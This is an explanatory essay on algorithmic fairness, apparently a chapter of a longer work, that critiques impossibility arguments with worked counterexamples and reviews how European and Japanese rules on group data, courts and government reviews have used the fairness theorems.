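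*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) contains a Lean proof about a statistical model meant to represent an employer that obeys the four-fifths rule. A statistician can compare an actual employer's selections with this model to test whether they break the rule. The proof shows that, in the model, one group's chance of selection is at least four-fifths of the other's. It does not show whether any actual employer obeys the rule.

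### A correct proof and the wrong applicants

Albarghouthi and colleagues imagine a government agency publishing a population model, perhaps based on census data, that companies would have to check their programs against. They also warn that a program can be fair for one pool of applicants and unfair for another. The people who apply for a particular job may differ a good deal from the people in a census.

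Suppose a company uses the repaired hiring program, which has a proved ratio of 0.95. In the official model, minority applicants average ten years of experience, like everyone else. Minority applicants to this company average seven, because local firms refused to hire them until recently. The program hires 87% of other applicants but only 65% of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.74. The proof is still correct, but it applies to the applicants in the model, who have different experience from the company's actual applicants.

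As a partial remedy, Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair on real applicants as they arrive. This replaces the population model with the people the program judges. The tool would eventually detect the unfairness, but only after the program had rejected some applicants.

Now suppose the official model is right, but the program only recommends applicants to a manager. From 1,000 applicants in each group, it recommends 868 from outside the minority and 824 from the minority. The manager hires one in four of the first group and one in six of the second, perhaps because current employees vouch for people they know. That makes 217 hires and 137, a ratio of 0.63. The ratios for the two stages multiply, so the program's ratio of 0.95 can't make up for the manager's ratio of 0.67.

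A verifier could cover the whole hiring process only if someone also described the hiring manager's choices as a program. Someone could estimate that program from past hiring, but the proof would hold only while the manager kept choosing the same way. If the proof covered only the software, the company could still truthfully call the software "mathematically proven fair" when applicants complained about who got the jobs, which also depends on the manager.

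## The claim that banning the use of group data makes fairness impossible

A verifier like FairSquare needs a description of how the groups differ. Many organisations don't have one, and data-protection law limits what they may collect. In July 2026 the fairness researcher Toshihiro Kamishima argued in the talk *Impossibility between Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning* that some privacy and AI rules therefore require something mathematically impossible. One step of the argument is false, but a weaker version of its conclusion is true.

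### The argument

*Fairness through unawareness* is the idea that a decision is fair if the decision-maker does not use group membership. Kamishima defines it as a ban on group data both when a program learns a rule and when it applies the rule. In symbols, such a *blind* rule satisfies D ⫫ G | X, which means that among people with the same features X, the decision D is independent of the group G.

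Kamishima also counts this as individual fairness, because it treats like cases alike. But people with the same recorded features are alike only if the records are accurate, an assumption known as the "what you see is what you get" axiom.

The argument, which Kamishima traces to 2016 work by Žliobaitė, runs as follows:

1. A blind rule satisfies D ⫫ G | X.
2. Statistical parity requires D ⫫ G.
3. Both can hold only if the features are independent of the group (X ⫫ G) or the decisions are independent of the features (D ⫫ X).
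4. Features are never independent of the group in practice, because there are many of them and nobody controls them.
5. Decisions that are independent of the features are random guesses.

Kamishima concludes that no person or program can usefully satisfy both criteria, so a regulator has to choose one.

### The false step

Line 3 is false. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 100 places at a college that knows only each applicant's level, which is 1, 2 or 3. It admits everyone at level 1, a random half of those at level 2 and nobody at level 3.

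| | Group A | Group B | Chance of admission | Chance of graduating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 50 | 25 | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 30% |
| Level 3 | 50 | 25 | 0% | 10% |

The college admits 50 people from each group, so the rule has exact statistical parity. It is also blind, because it uses only the levels. The levels are not independent of the group, and the decisions are not independent of the levels. The rule is not a random guess, since 75% of the people it admits would graduate, compared with 15% of those it rejects. With 100 places, no other rule would produce more graduates.

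The step does hold for a feature with only two values. Suppose the rule admits people who have some qualification with probability d₁ and people who lack it with probability d₀. If a share a of group A and a share b of group B have the qualification, the gap between the groups' admission rates is

(a − b) × (d₁ − d₀)

This product is zero only in Kamishima's two cases: a = b, where the feature is independent of the group, and d₁ = d₀, where the decision is independent of the feature.

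With three values, the gap is a sum of three terms, which can cancel. In the example, the shares of the two groups at each level differ by 0.25, −0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying by the chances of admission gives

0.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0

A blind rule sets one chance of admission for each value of the feature, and statistical parity imposes one equation on those chances. If the feature has two values and the groups have them in different proportions, only rules that give everyone the same chance satisfy the equation. With three or more values, other rules always satisfy it too. Error-rate balance imposes two equations, so four values are enough to guarantee a blind rule that satisfies it without giving everyone the same chance.

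Kamishima (2023), in *On the Impossibility of Formal Fairness Criteria*, had already argued that fairness criteria exclude one another even in relaxed form. The college's rule meets both of these criteria exactly.

A college that wants equal admission rates can look for a rule that makes the terms cancel. A defender of line 3 could call such cancellation a coincidence, and it would be one if the college had chosen its rule without regard to the groups.

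### When blindness does get in the way

Some of these solutions are absurd. In the earlier example of a college with 60 places, group B's test scores have the same distribution as group A's, but ten points lower. The college could admit everyone who scored 75 and a random half of those who scored 70. This would admit 30 people from each group without using group membership, but it would reject everyone who scored 80 or more.

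No sensible rule based only on those scores would do better. Suppose the college never gives a lower score a better chance of admission than a higher one. This amounts to choosing a cutoff, perhaps at random, and a larger share of group A scores above every cutoff that separates any applicants. The groups' admission rates can then be equal only if every applicant has the same chance. Kamishima's conclusion is therefore correct for a single score on which one group is ahead at every cutoff, provided that the rule can't favor lower scores over higher ones.

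Using other features can make fairness possible without group data. If everyone in group A went to one school and everyone in group B to another, the college could require a score of 85 from applicants from the first school and 75 from applicants from the second. The rule would be blind in the formal sense, since it uses only scores and schools, but it would make the same decisions as separate cutoffs by group. Someone who wants blindness because they object to treating the groups differently would presumably object to this rule too.

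### What a designer has to know

Kamishima also claims that an organisation must collect group data to satisfy any criterion other than unawareness. A lottery is a counterexample, because it satisfies statistical parity and error-rate balance whoever the applicants are. But a designer who knows nothing about the groups can guarantee parity only by using a lottery. If a rule gives two kinds of people different chances, one group might consist entirely of the first kind and the other entirely of the second, in which case the groups would have different selection rates.

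The college with three levels has 75 applicants at level 1, 50 at level 2 and 75 at level 3. Suppose group A had instead contained all 75 applicants at level 1 and 25 of those at level 2, while group B had contained the rest. The same rule would then admit 87.5% of group A and 12.5% of group B on average. Without group data, the college's files would look the same whichever way the groups were divided.

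So a designer needs some information about the groups, but doesn't necessarily need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Designing a rule, checking it and applying it require different amounts of group information.

To design its rule, the college needed only the share of each group at each level, which might come from a survey or published statistics. For error-rate balance, it would also need to know how the outcomes were distributed.

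Group data about individuals can help when a program learns from past decisions. Suppose a company's managers used to pay $2,000 more for each year of education, but paid members of group B $8,000 less than equally educated members of group A. The company trains a linear model to predict salaries from education alone. The model's estimate of the value of a year of education is

b + β × Cov(x, g)/Var(x)

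where b is the true value of a year, β is the pay penalty, x is years of education, and g is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. If the groups are equal in size, average 14 and 12 years of education, and have a variance of 3 within each group, this is 2,000 + (−8,000) × (−0.5)/4, or $3,000. The model mistakes part of the old penalty for a return to education. Applied to new staff, it would pay group B $6,000 less on average, although the difference in education accounts for only $4,000.

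If the company includes group membership in the training data, the model can estimate the $2,000 and the $8,000 separately. The company can then discard the penalty and use the $2,000 for everyone, without asking new staff which group they belong to. Kamishima's definition of unawareness forbids this because the model uses group data during training. The formula D ⫫ G | X allows it because the formula restricts only the finished rule. The definition and the formula are therefore not equivalent, and a law could ban group data in only one of the two stages, training or decision-making.

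To measure the gap between groups' selection rates, an organisation has to link decisions to groups for at least a sample of the people it judged. It can guess people's groups from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make the gap look smaller. Suppose two groups are equal in size, the guesses are wrong for 20% of each group, and these mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. If the true selection rates are 50% and 20%, the measured rates will be 44% and 26%, so a 30-point gap will look like an 18-point gap.

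Applying a rule with separate cutoffs for each group requires group data for every applicant, while applying a blind rule requires none. Calibration can require group data too, as with the risk scores mentioned earlier, which overstate women's risk if they ignore sex.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include data revealing ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. They don't include sex or age, so a bank can compare its treatment of men and women under the ordinary rules for personal data. The regulation doesn't cover truly anonymous statistics, so a designer can use published figures about ethnic groups. Kamishima's description of the GDPR as a ban on collecting sensitive information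 is therefore too broad.

The restrictions do affect the use of individual records on ethnicity, whether to design a rule or to check it. A company could ask for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may be afraid to refuse. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* that in many circumstances the GDPR prohibits using such data to prevent discrimination. ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* describes a further limit on applying a rule, which is that automated decisions based on special categories of data require explicit consent or a public-interest justification.

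Kamishima told the audience that the EU's AI Act had resolved the conflict and cited Article 10(5)(f). Point (f) only requires organisations to record why they needed the data. The permission to use such data was in the opening words of Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending and policing.

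Three weeks after the talk, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and put a broader permission in a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. These additional organisations may process the data only if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. All of them must meet these conditions:

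- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit the data's reuse and protect people's privacy, for example by replacing their names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
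- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The article therefore permits some use of individual group data for designing and checking a rule. How much it permits depends partly on whether finding a fair rule mathematically requires such data. If published shares are enough, as they were for the college with three levels, the first condition rules out collecting applicants' ethnicity for that purpose. The condition about other parties could also make checking harder because, read literally, it stops a company from giving the data to an outside auditor.

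Article 4a gives little support for using group data when applying a rule. A bank with separate cutoffs for each ethnic group would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used those cutoffs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data after correcting the bias. The GDPR's other requirements also remain in force, so the AI Act does not simply override it, as Kamishima's slide states. Separate cutoffs by ethnicity could also count as direct discrimination under European equality law.

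The duty to examine data for bias has not yet begun for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Providers of these systems may therefore use sensitive data to check for bias before the Act requires them to.

In January 2026, according to Mondaq, European data-protection authorities listed this wider use of special categories of data for bias detection among their main concerns about the proposal. Their worry is reasonable, because leaked data on ethnicity or sexual orientation can seriously harm applicants, whatever the reason for collecting it.

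A separate proposal to change the GDPR itself includes a legal ground for processing sensitive data in AI systems where removing the data isn't feasible, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* reports, but the proposal is not yet law.

### The Japanese guideline

Kamishima's other main example is a footnote in the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications publishes. Version 1.2, from March 2026, includes among its examples of "potential biases" a system that infers race or gender from related information after both have been removed from the data. Kamishima reads this as a request for statistical parity without the use of group data.

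The text does not support that reading. The footnote says that removing race and gender may not be enough, which is consistent with Kamishima's own view of unawareness. It does not say that developers should remove them, and it does not mention equal selection rates. The footnoted sentence calls on businesses to watch for hidden biases and consult people from varied backgrounds.

Elsewhere, the guideline recommends that developers train models on representative data and check their systems for "unfair bias", meaning a disadvantage to particular people or groups that has no rational explanation. A difference in selection rates that has a rational explanation would therefore not count as unfair bias. The guideline also states that some bias is unavoidable and that privacy, accuracy and fairness can conflict, and it leaves businesses to decide what is tolerable. It is not binding either, and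 One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) notes that Japan's AI law contains no penalties.

For all three tasks, the guideline refers businesses to existing privacy law instead of setting its own limits on group data. That law can make it difficult to check for gaps between groups. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2025) reports that businesses must get people's consent before obtaining sensitive personal information, and that Japan's privacy regulator was considering removing this requirement for some AI uses. By January 2026 the regulator had published a reform policy after considering how consent should work when businesses use data only for statistics, including AI development. Where consent is still necessary, a developer can measure racial gaps only among people who agree, who may not be typical of everyone the system is used to assess.

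## How courts, governments and advocates have used the theorems

No court is known to have based a decision on the impossibility theorems, but lawyers, government agencies and commentators have used them for conflicting purposes. Some use them to excuse a gap between groups, some to oppose risk scores altogether, and some to press organisations to say which criterion they have chosen. A few scholars conclude that statistical criteria are the wrong thing to argue about.

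### In and around the courts

Before anyone had published a proof, Northpointe defended the gap in its score's error rates by telling ProPublica that even an unbiased score will produce unequal error rates if the groups "happen to have different distributions of scores". The theorems later formalised this defence, although the same arithmetic holds for biased rules. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to the word "happen". Green accepts that Black Americans are at higher risk of committing crimes, even after allowing for biased arrests, but attributes this to past and present discrimination. On this view, an accurate score can still lead a court to punish people for conditions that were forced on them.

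Opponents of risk scores have used the theorems too. In a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, Richardson and colleagues argued against statistical risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system, partly on the grounds that "different racial fairness metrics are currently irreconcilable". The word "currently" is misleading if readers take it to mean that better software might soon reconcile them. Outside special cases, the metrics can be reconciled only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

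*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024), a survey in *Communications of the ACM* of responses to the theorems, quotes the brief. Raghavan, who helped prove one of the theorems, points out that they also apply to human decisions, so they give a court no reason to prefer a magistrate's personal judgment to a score.

The brief's conclusion needs another premise, such as the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's view that punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they are likely to do. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to stop predicting, with or without software, but that reason would be just as strong if all the fairness criteria were compatible.

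### Official advice to choose

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, published in November 2020, is the British government's main review of the subject. It advises that people "must choose which notions of fairness are appropriate for a particular algorithm" when they build the model, because no model can satisfy every definition at once. It cites both 2016 theorems in a case study of COMPAS.

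This advice is a reasonable use of the theorems. If a designer can't meet every criterion, the finished system will favour some over others whether or not anyone intended it. The advice also depends on the normative premise that the designer should choose among the criteria deliberately and in advance, though few people would reject it.

The review's own examples are less reliable. In one, a bank wants men and women to have the same chance of a loan, both overall and when they have the same income. Because British men earn more on average, the review calls it "mathematically impossible" to do both. But suppose that 60% of men earn £50,000, 60% of women earn £40,000, and everyone else earns £20,000. Men then earn £38,000 on average and women £32,000. A bank that lends to everyone earning at least £30,000 approves 60% of each sex and treats people with the same income alike. With a cutoff like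 this, the two aims conflict only if a larger share of men than of women meet it. A difference in average income doesn't guarantee that, though it is likely in practice.

The case study of COMPAS makes a similar mistake. It claims that a calibrated model must flag more people in the group with the higher rate of reoffending, and must therefore produce more false positives there. Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B will be rearrested. A score predicts perfectly for group A. In group B it gives half the people 0.6 and the other half 0.2, and both scores match the actual rearrest rates. A cutoff of 0.5 flags half of each group, but the false positive rate is zero in group A and 33% in group B. The theorem guarantees a gap in errors but doesn't determine which group has more of them. A public body that followed this reasoning could therefore look for the harm in the wrong place.

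The review says there is "no clear decision-making framework" for making this choice. It suggests finding out what the people affected expect and considering how large the effects will be. It also warns that American fairness software may not suit British law, which usually prohibits quotas based on characteristics such as race and sex and so rules out some mathematically possible options.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in its guidance on AI bias. It says that anyone choosing a metric should "recognize the impossibility of satisfying certain mathematical fairness constraints at once", except in special cases, and gives the conflict between calibration and balance as its example. It adds that a system can be less biased and still perform well.

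NIST also describes how statisticians have tested for discrimination in American employment and lending cases for decades. They check whether a system's outcomes differ between groups by more than chance would explain, and sometimes whether the system works about equally well for each group. Strict versions of these two tests could conflict, much as statistical parity conflicts with calibration. Employment law can use both because it doesn't require exact equality, so a theorem about exact equality has little force against it. If the gap in hiring rates is large enough, the employer must justify its rule, and may succeed.

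In *Fair-Enough AI*, the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky complain that AI policy documents avoid setting priorities because they offer little guidance on choosing between kinds of fairness. They also complain that many documents condemn a tool for one kind of unfairness without addressing whether the remedy would worsen another. The first complaint applies to both the British review and the American guidance, but the second doesn't, since both warn about conflicts between kinds of fairness. Setting priorities for bail, loans and job interviews in one document would be hard, and a legislature or a regulator for each field is better placed to do it.

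Popular accounts can make the conflict between fairness goals look worse than it is. RAND's *Algorithms Teach Us Why Equity Is Hard* (2022) compares meeting two such goals to pinning down both sides of a seesaw. One side of a seesaw must rise as the other falls, but a more accurate score can reduce the gap in errors between groups and stay calibrated. The article also explains that a stricter standard for diagnosing cancer would cause fewer false alarms but make a negative result less reassuring. Doctors would face that choice even if all their patients belonged to one group, so it is a different problem from the one in the theorems.

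### The hiring "trilemma"

In 2026 the economics website Econlib published an argument that employers face a "fairness trilemma". An employer might want efficiency, representation and formal neutrality, but can supposedly have only two of them. The argument, which summarises a working paper, uses a simple model with these assumptions:

- The employer has a fixed number of jobs and applicants from two groups.
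- A program estimates each applicant's chance of success, and efficiency means hiring the applicants with the highest estimates.
- Group A has a higher average estimate than group B because of unequal schooling and experience.
- Representation means that the groups' shares of the jobs roughly match their shares of the applicants.
- Neutrality means that everyone faces the same threshold.

These assumptions alone don't make the three goals conflict. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 20 of whom have a 90% chance of success. The rest have a 60% chance in group A and a 40% chance in group B. An employer with 40 jobs can set one threshold, hire the 20 strongest applicants from each group, and meet all three goals. The argument also needs a larger share of group A to be above the threshold that fills the jobs.

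The following applicants meet that assumption:

| Chance of success | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 30 | 50 |

With 40 jobs, the employer could choose among these policies:

| Policy | Hired from A | Hired from B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 30 | 10 | 32 |
| Separate thresholds | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Lottery | 20 | 20 | about 22 |

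Even here, not every pair of the goals is achievable. The 40 strongest applicants include only 10 from group B, so any representative selection leaves out some of the strongest, even if the employer gives up neutrality. Separate thresholds choose the strongest applicants *within* each group, which is a weaker kind of efficiency. A single threshold can't produce representative hiring, whereas a lottery can while treating everyone alike, but it ignores the estimates.

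The triangle also doesn't show how large the losses are. In this example, separate thresholds lose two expected successes and the lottery loses almost ten. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers from using different cutoffs on employment tests for groups defined by race or sex, so they can't legally choose the policy with the smaller loss for those groups.

Econlib presents Amazon's abandoned recruiting program as an example of the trilemma, calling it efficient and neutral but unrepresentative. The program learned from past résumés and hiring decisions, mostly about men, and marked down résumés that seemed to come from women. But a program that imitates past hiring may predict job performance poorly. If it underrated good female engineers, correcting this would have improved both efficiency and representation.

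Econlib's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the triangle, is that employers should state which goal they are willing to relax and leave discretion where others can check it, for instance by documenting each time a manager overrules the program.

### From a criterion to its results

Meeting a chosen criterion doesn't ensure a good result. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan 2025) describes companies that sell software that scores job applicants on video interviews or computer games. These companies advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether the scores predict job performance. When German journalists tested one product, Retorio, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf.

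Software that chose applicants at random would, on average, have equal selection and error rates across groups, so it could pass an audit of both. When base rates differ between groups, only an uninformative score can make both kinds of rate perfectly equal at every cutoff. An employer whose software achieves this should therefore check whether its score is informative.

The economist Megan Stevenson found that the introduction of pretrial risk assessment in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black defendants statewide, although release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups within the same county. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities.

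Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its release rate rises by 10 percentage points for both groups after judges start using a risk score. A city has 500 of each, and its rate rises by 2 points for both. Across the two places, the release rate rises by 7.1 points for white defendants and 3.3 points for Black defendants. Testing the score against every fairness criterion would not have revealed this gap, because the gap came from how judges responded to the score.

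### Changing what happens around the prediction

Raghavan finds no consensus on how to respond to the theorems. Specialists in risk assessment mostly keep calibration, so that officials have accurate information. Others want to reduce gaps in error rates because mistakes harm the people being judged. Some researchers ask the public which criteria matter, and others look for technical compromises.

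One compromise lets software pass difficult cases to a person. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B will be rearrested. The software sends a judge 20 people from group A, 18 of whom will be rearrested. Of the 80 left in group A, 32 will be rearrested, so the base rate among the people the software still assesses is 40% in both groups. The software could then satisfy both calibration and balance, and its vendor could truthfully advertise this. But everyone the judge sees would belong to group A, and as Raghavan notes, the theorem still applies to the process as a whole.

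Green thinks such compromises are too narrow. A perfectly accurate risk tool, the best case under the theorems, would satisfy both calibration and error-rate balance but could still leave injustice in place. If Black defendants reoffended more often because of unjust social conditions, courts using the tool would still jail a larger share of them.

Green proposes that reformers first ask two questions. Do the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and do the decisions make that hierarchy worse? If the answer to both is no, the usual fairness criteria are appropriate. Otherwise, reformers should consider changes of two kinds:

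- *Relational* reforms reduce the difference between the groups before anyone makes a prediction. For pretrial detention, these include better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which can reduce crime.
- *Structural* reforms reduce the harm that follows from an unfavourable prediction. A court could detain fewer people, or respond to high risk with practical support.

They should do this before asking whether software can help, for example by speeding up the removal of old criminal records. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not increase.

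Green describes relational and structural reforms as an escape from the impossibility of fairness. Relational reforms could literally provide one by equalizing base rates, since the incompatibility disappears when base rates are equal, but they may take decades. Structural reforms leave the incompatibility in place and make its consequences less severe. In Chouldechova's sentencing model, for example, cutting the maximum sentence from twelve months to one would shrink the gap in average sentence between Black and white defendants who were not rearrested from 2.6 months to about a week, without changing the scores.

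Replacing jail with support would change who is harmed by mistaken predictions. If a treatment programme has only 100 places, the court still has to predict who needs one, and its mistakes harm the people it overlooks. Raghavan agrees that the theorems would apply to these predictions, but suggests that the resulting differences between groups may trouble people less when the purpose is to help.

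### Whether an algorithm can be fair

Narayanan goes further, arguing that calling an algorithm fair or unfair because of its statistics is close to a category error. Fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including officials, rules and appeals. The Dutch government used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often from flawed data and without a chance to appeal. The scandal led the cabinet to resign in 2021. Equal error rates would not have helped someone who had no way to contest a false accusation.

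Narayanan also casts doubt on the official advice to choose a criterion in advance. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't usefully rank their values in the abstract, because how much of one value they would give up for another depends on the case. They discover their priorities by comparing particular policies. A county asked to choose between "predictive parity" and "error-rate balance" might not know which to pick. It could more easily compare COMPAS with the alternative described earlier, which wrongly flags 299 fewer Black defendants but misses 470 more who are arrested again. The theorems' formulas can be used to work out such alternatives.

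The choice of criterion can matter much less depending on whether the wider system uses risk scores to detain people. Stevenson and the legal scholar Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If a county agreed and stopped using risk scores to detain people, no group would have any false positives.

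But the charge of a category error is too strong. Anyone who records a whole system's decisions and outcomes can calculate its error rates, and the theorems apply to those rates too. Looking beyond the algorithm reveals harms that those rates don't measure, but the rates are still meaningful. Narayanan considers unequal error rates a meaningful warning sign, but objects to treating any fairness metric as a constraint that a system must satisfy.

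### The case for keeping formal criteria

Statistics can expose discrimination that would otherwise stay hidden. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a medical school's computer program discriminated against women and applicants with non-European names when choosing whom to interview. The program was designed to copy the school's human selectors, and agreed with them 90 to 95% of the time. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thinks that without the program, probably nobody would have demonstrated the selectors' bias.

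Fairness criteria have also led to changes in current systems. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with changes to how Facebook targets advertisements and to a risk tool used by British police. Wider reforms, such as improving schools to equalise base rates, may do more good, but they would come too late for defendants who are about to appear before a judge.

Raghavan points out that no realistic system can meet all the criteria, so if they are used as warning signs, every system will trigger at least one. An auditor can deal with this by looking at the size of the gap between groups. In Broward County, for example, the difference in base rates accounted for only part of the gap in false positive rates. The auditor can then look for the cause of the rest, which may or may not be innocent.

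Treating unequal error rates as a warning sign has little effect if an organisation can ignore them. Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who popularised equalized odds, argue that requiring equal error rates across groups gives institutions a reason to collect better data about every group. Under this rule, a bank can no longer save money by assessing a minority's applications carelessly. A regulator could preserve some of this incentive without demanding exact equality by requiring the bank to explain any gap above a certain size, much as employment law requires employers to justify large gaps in hiring.
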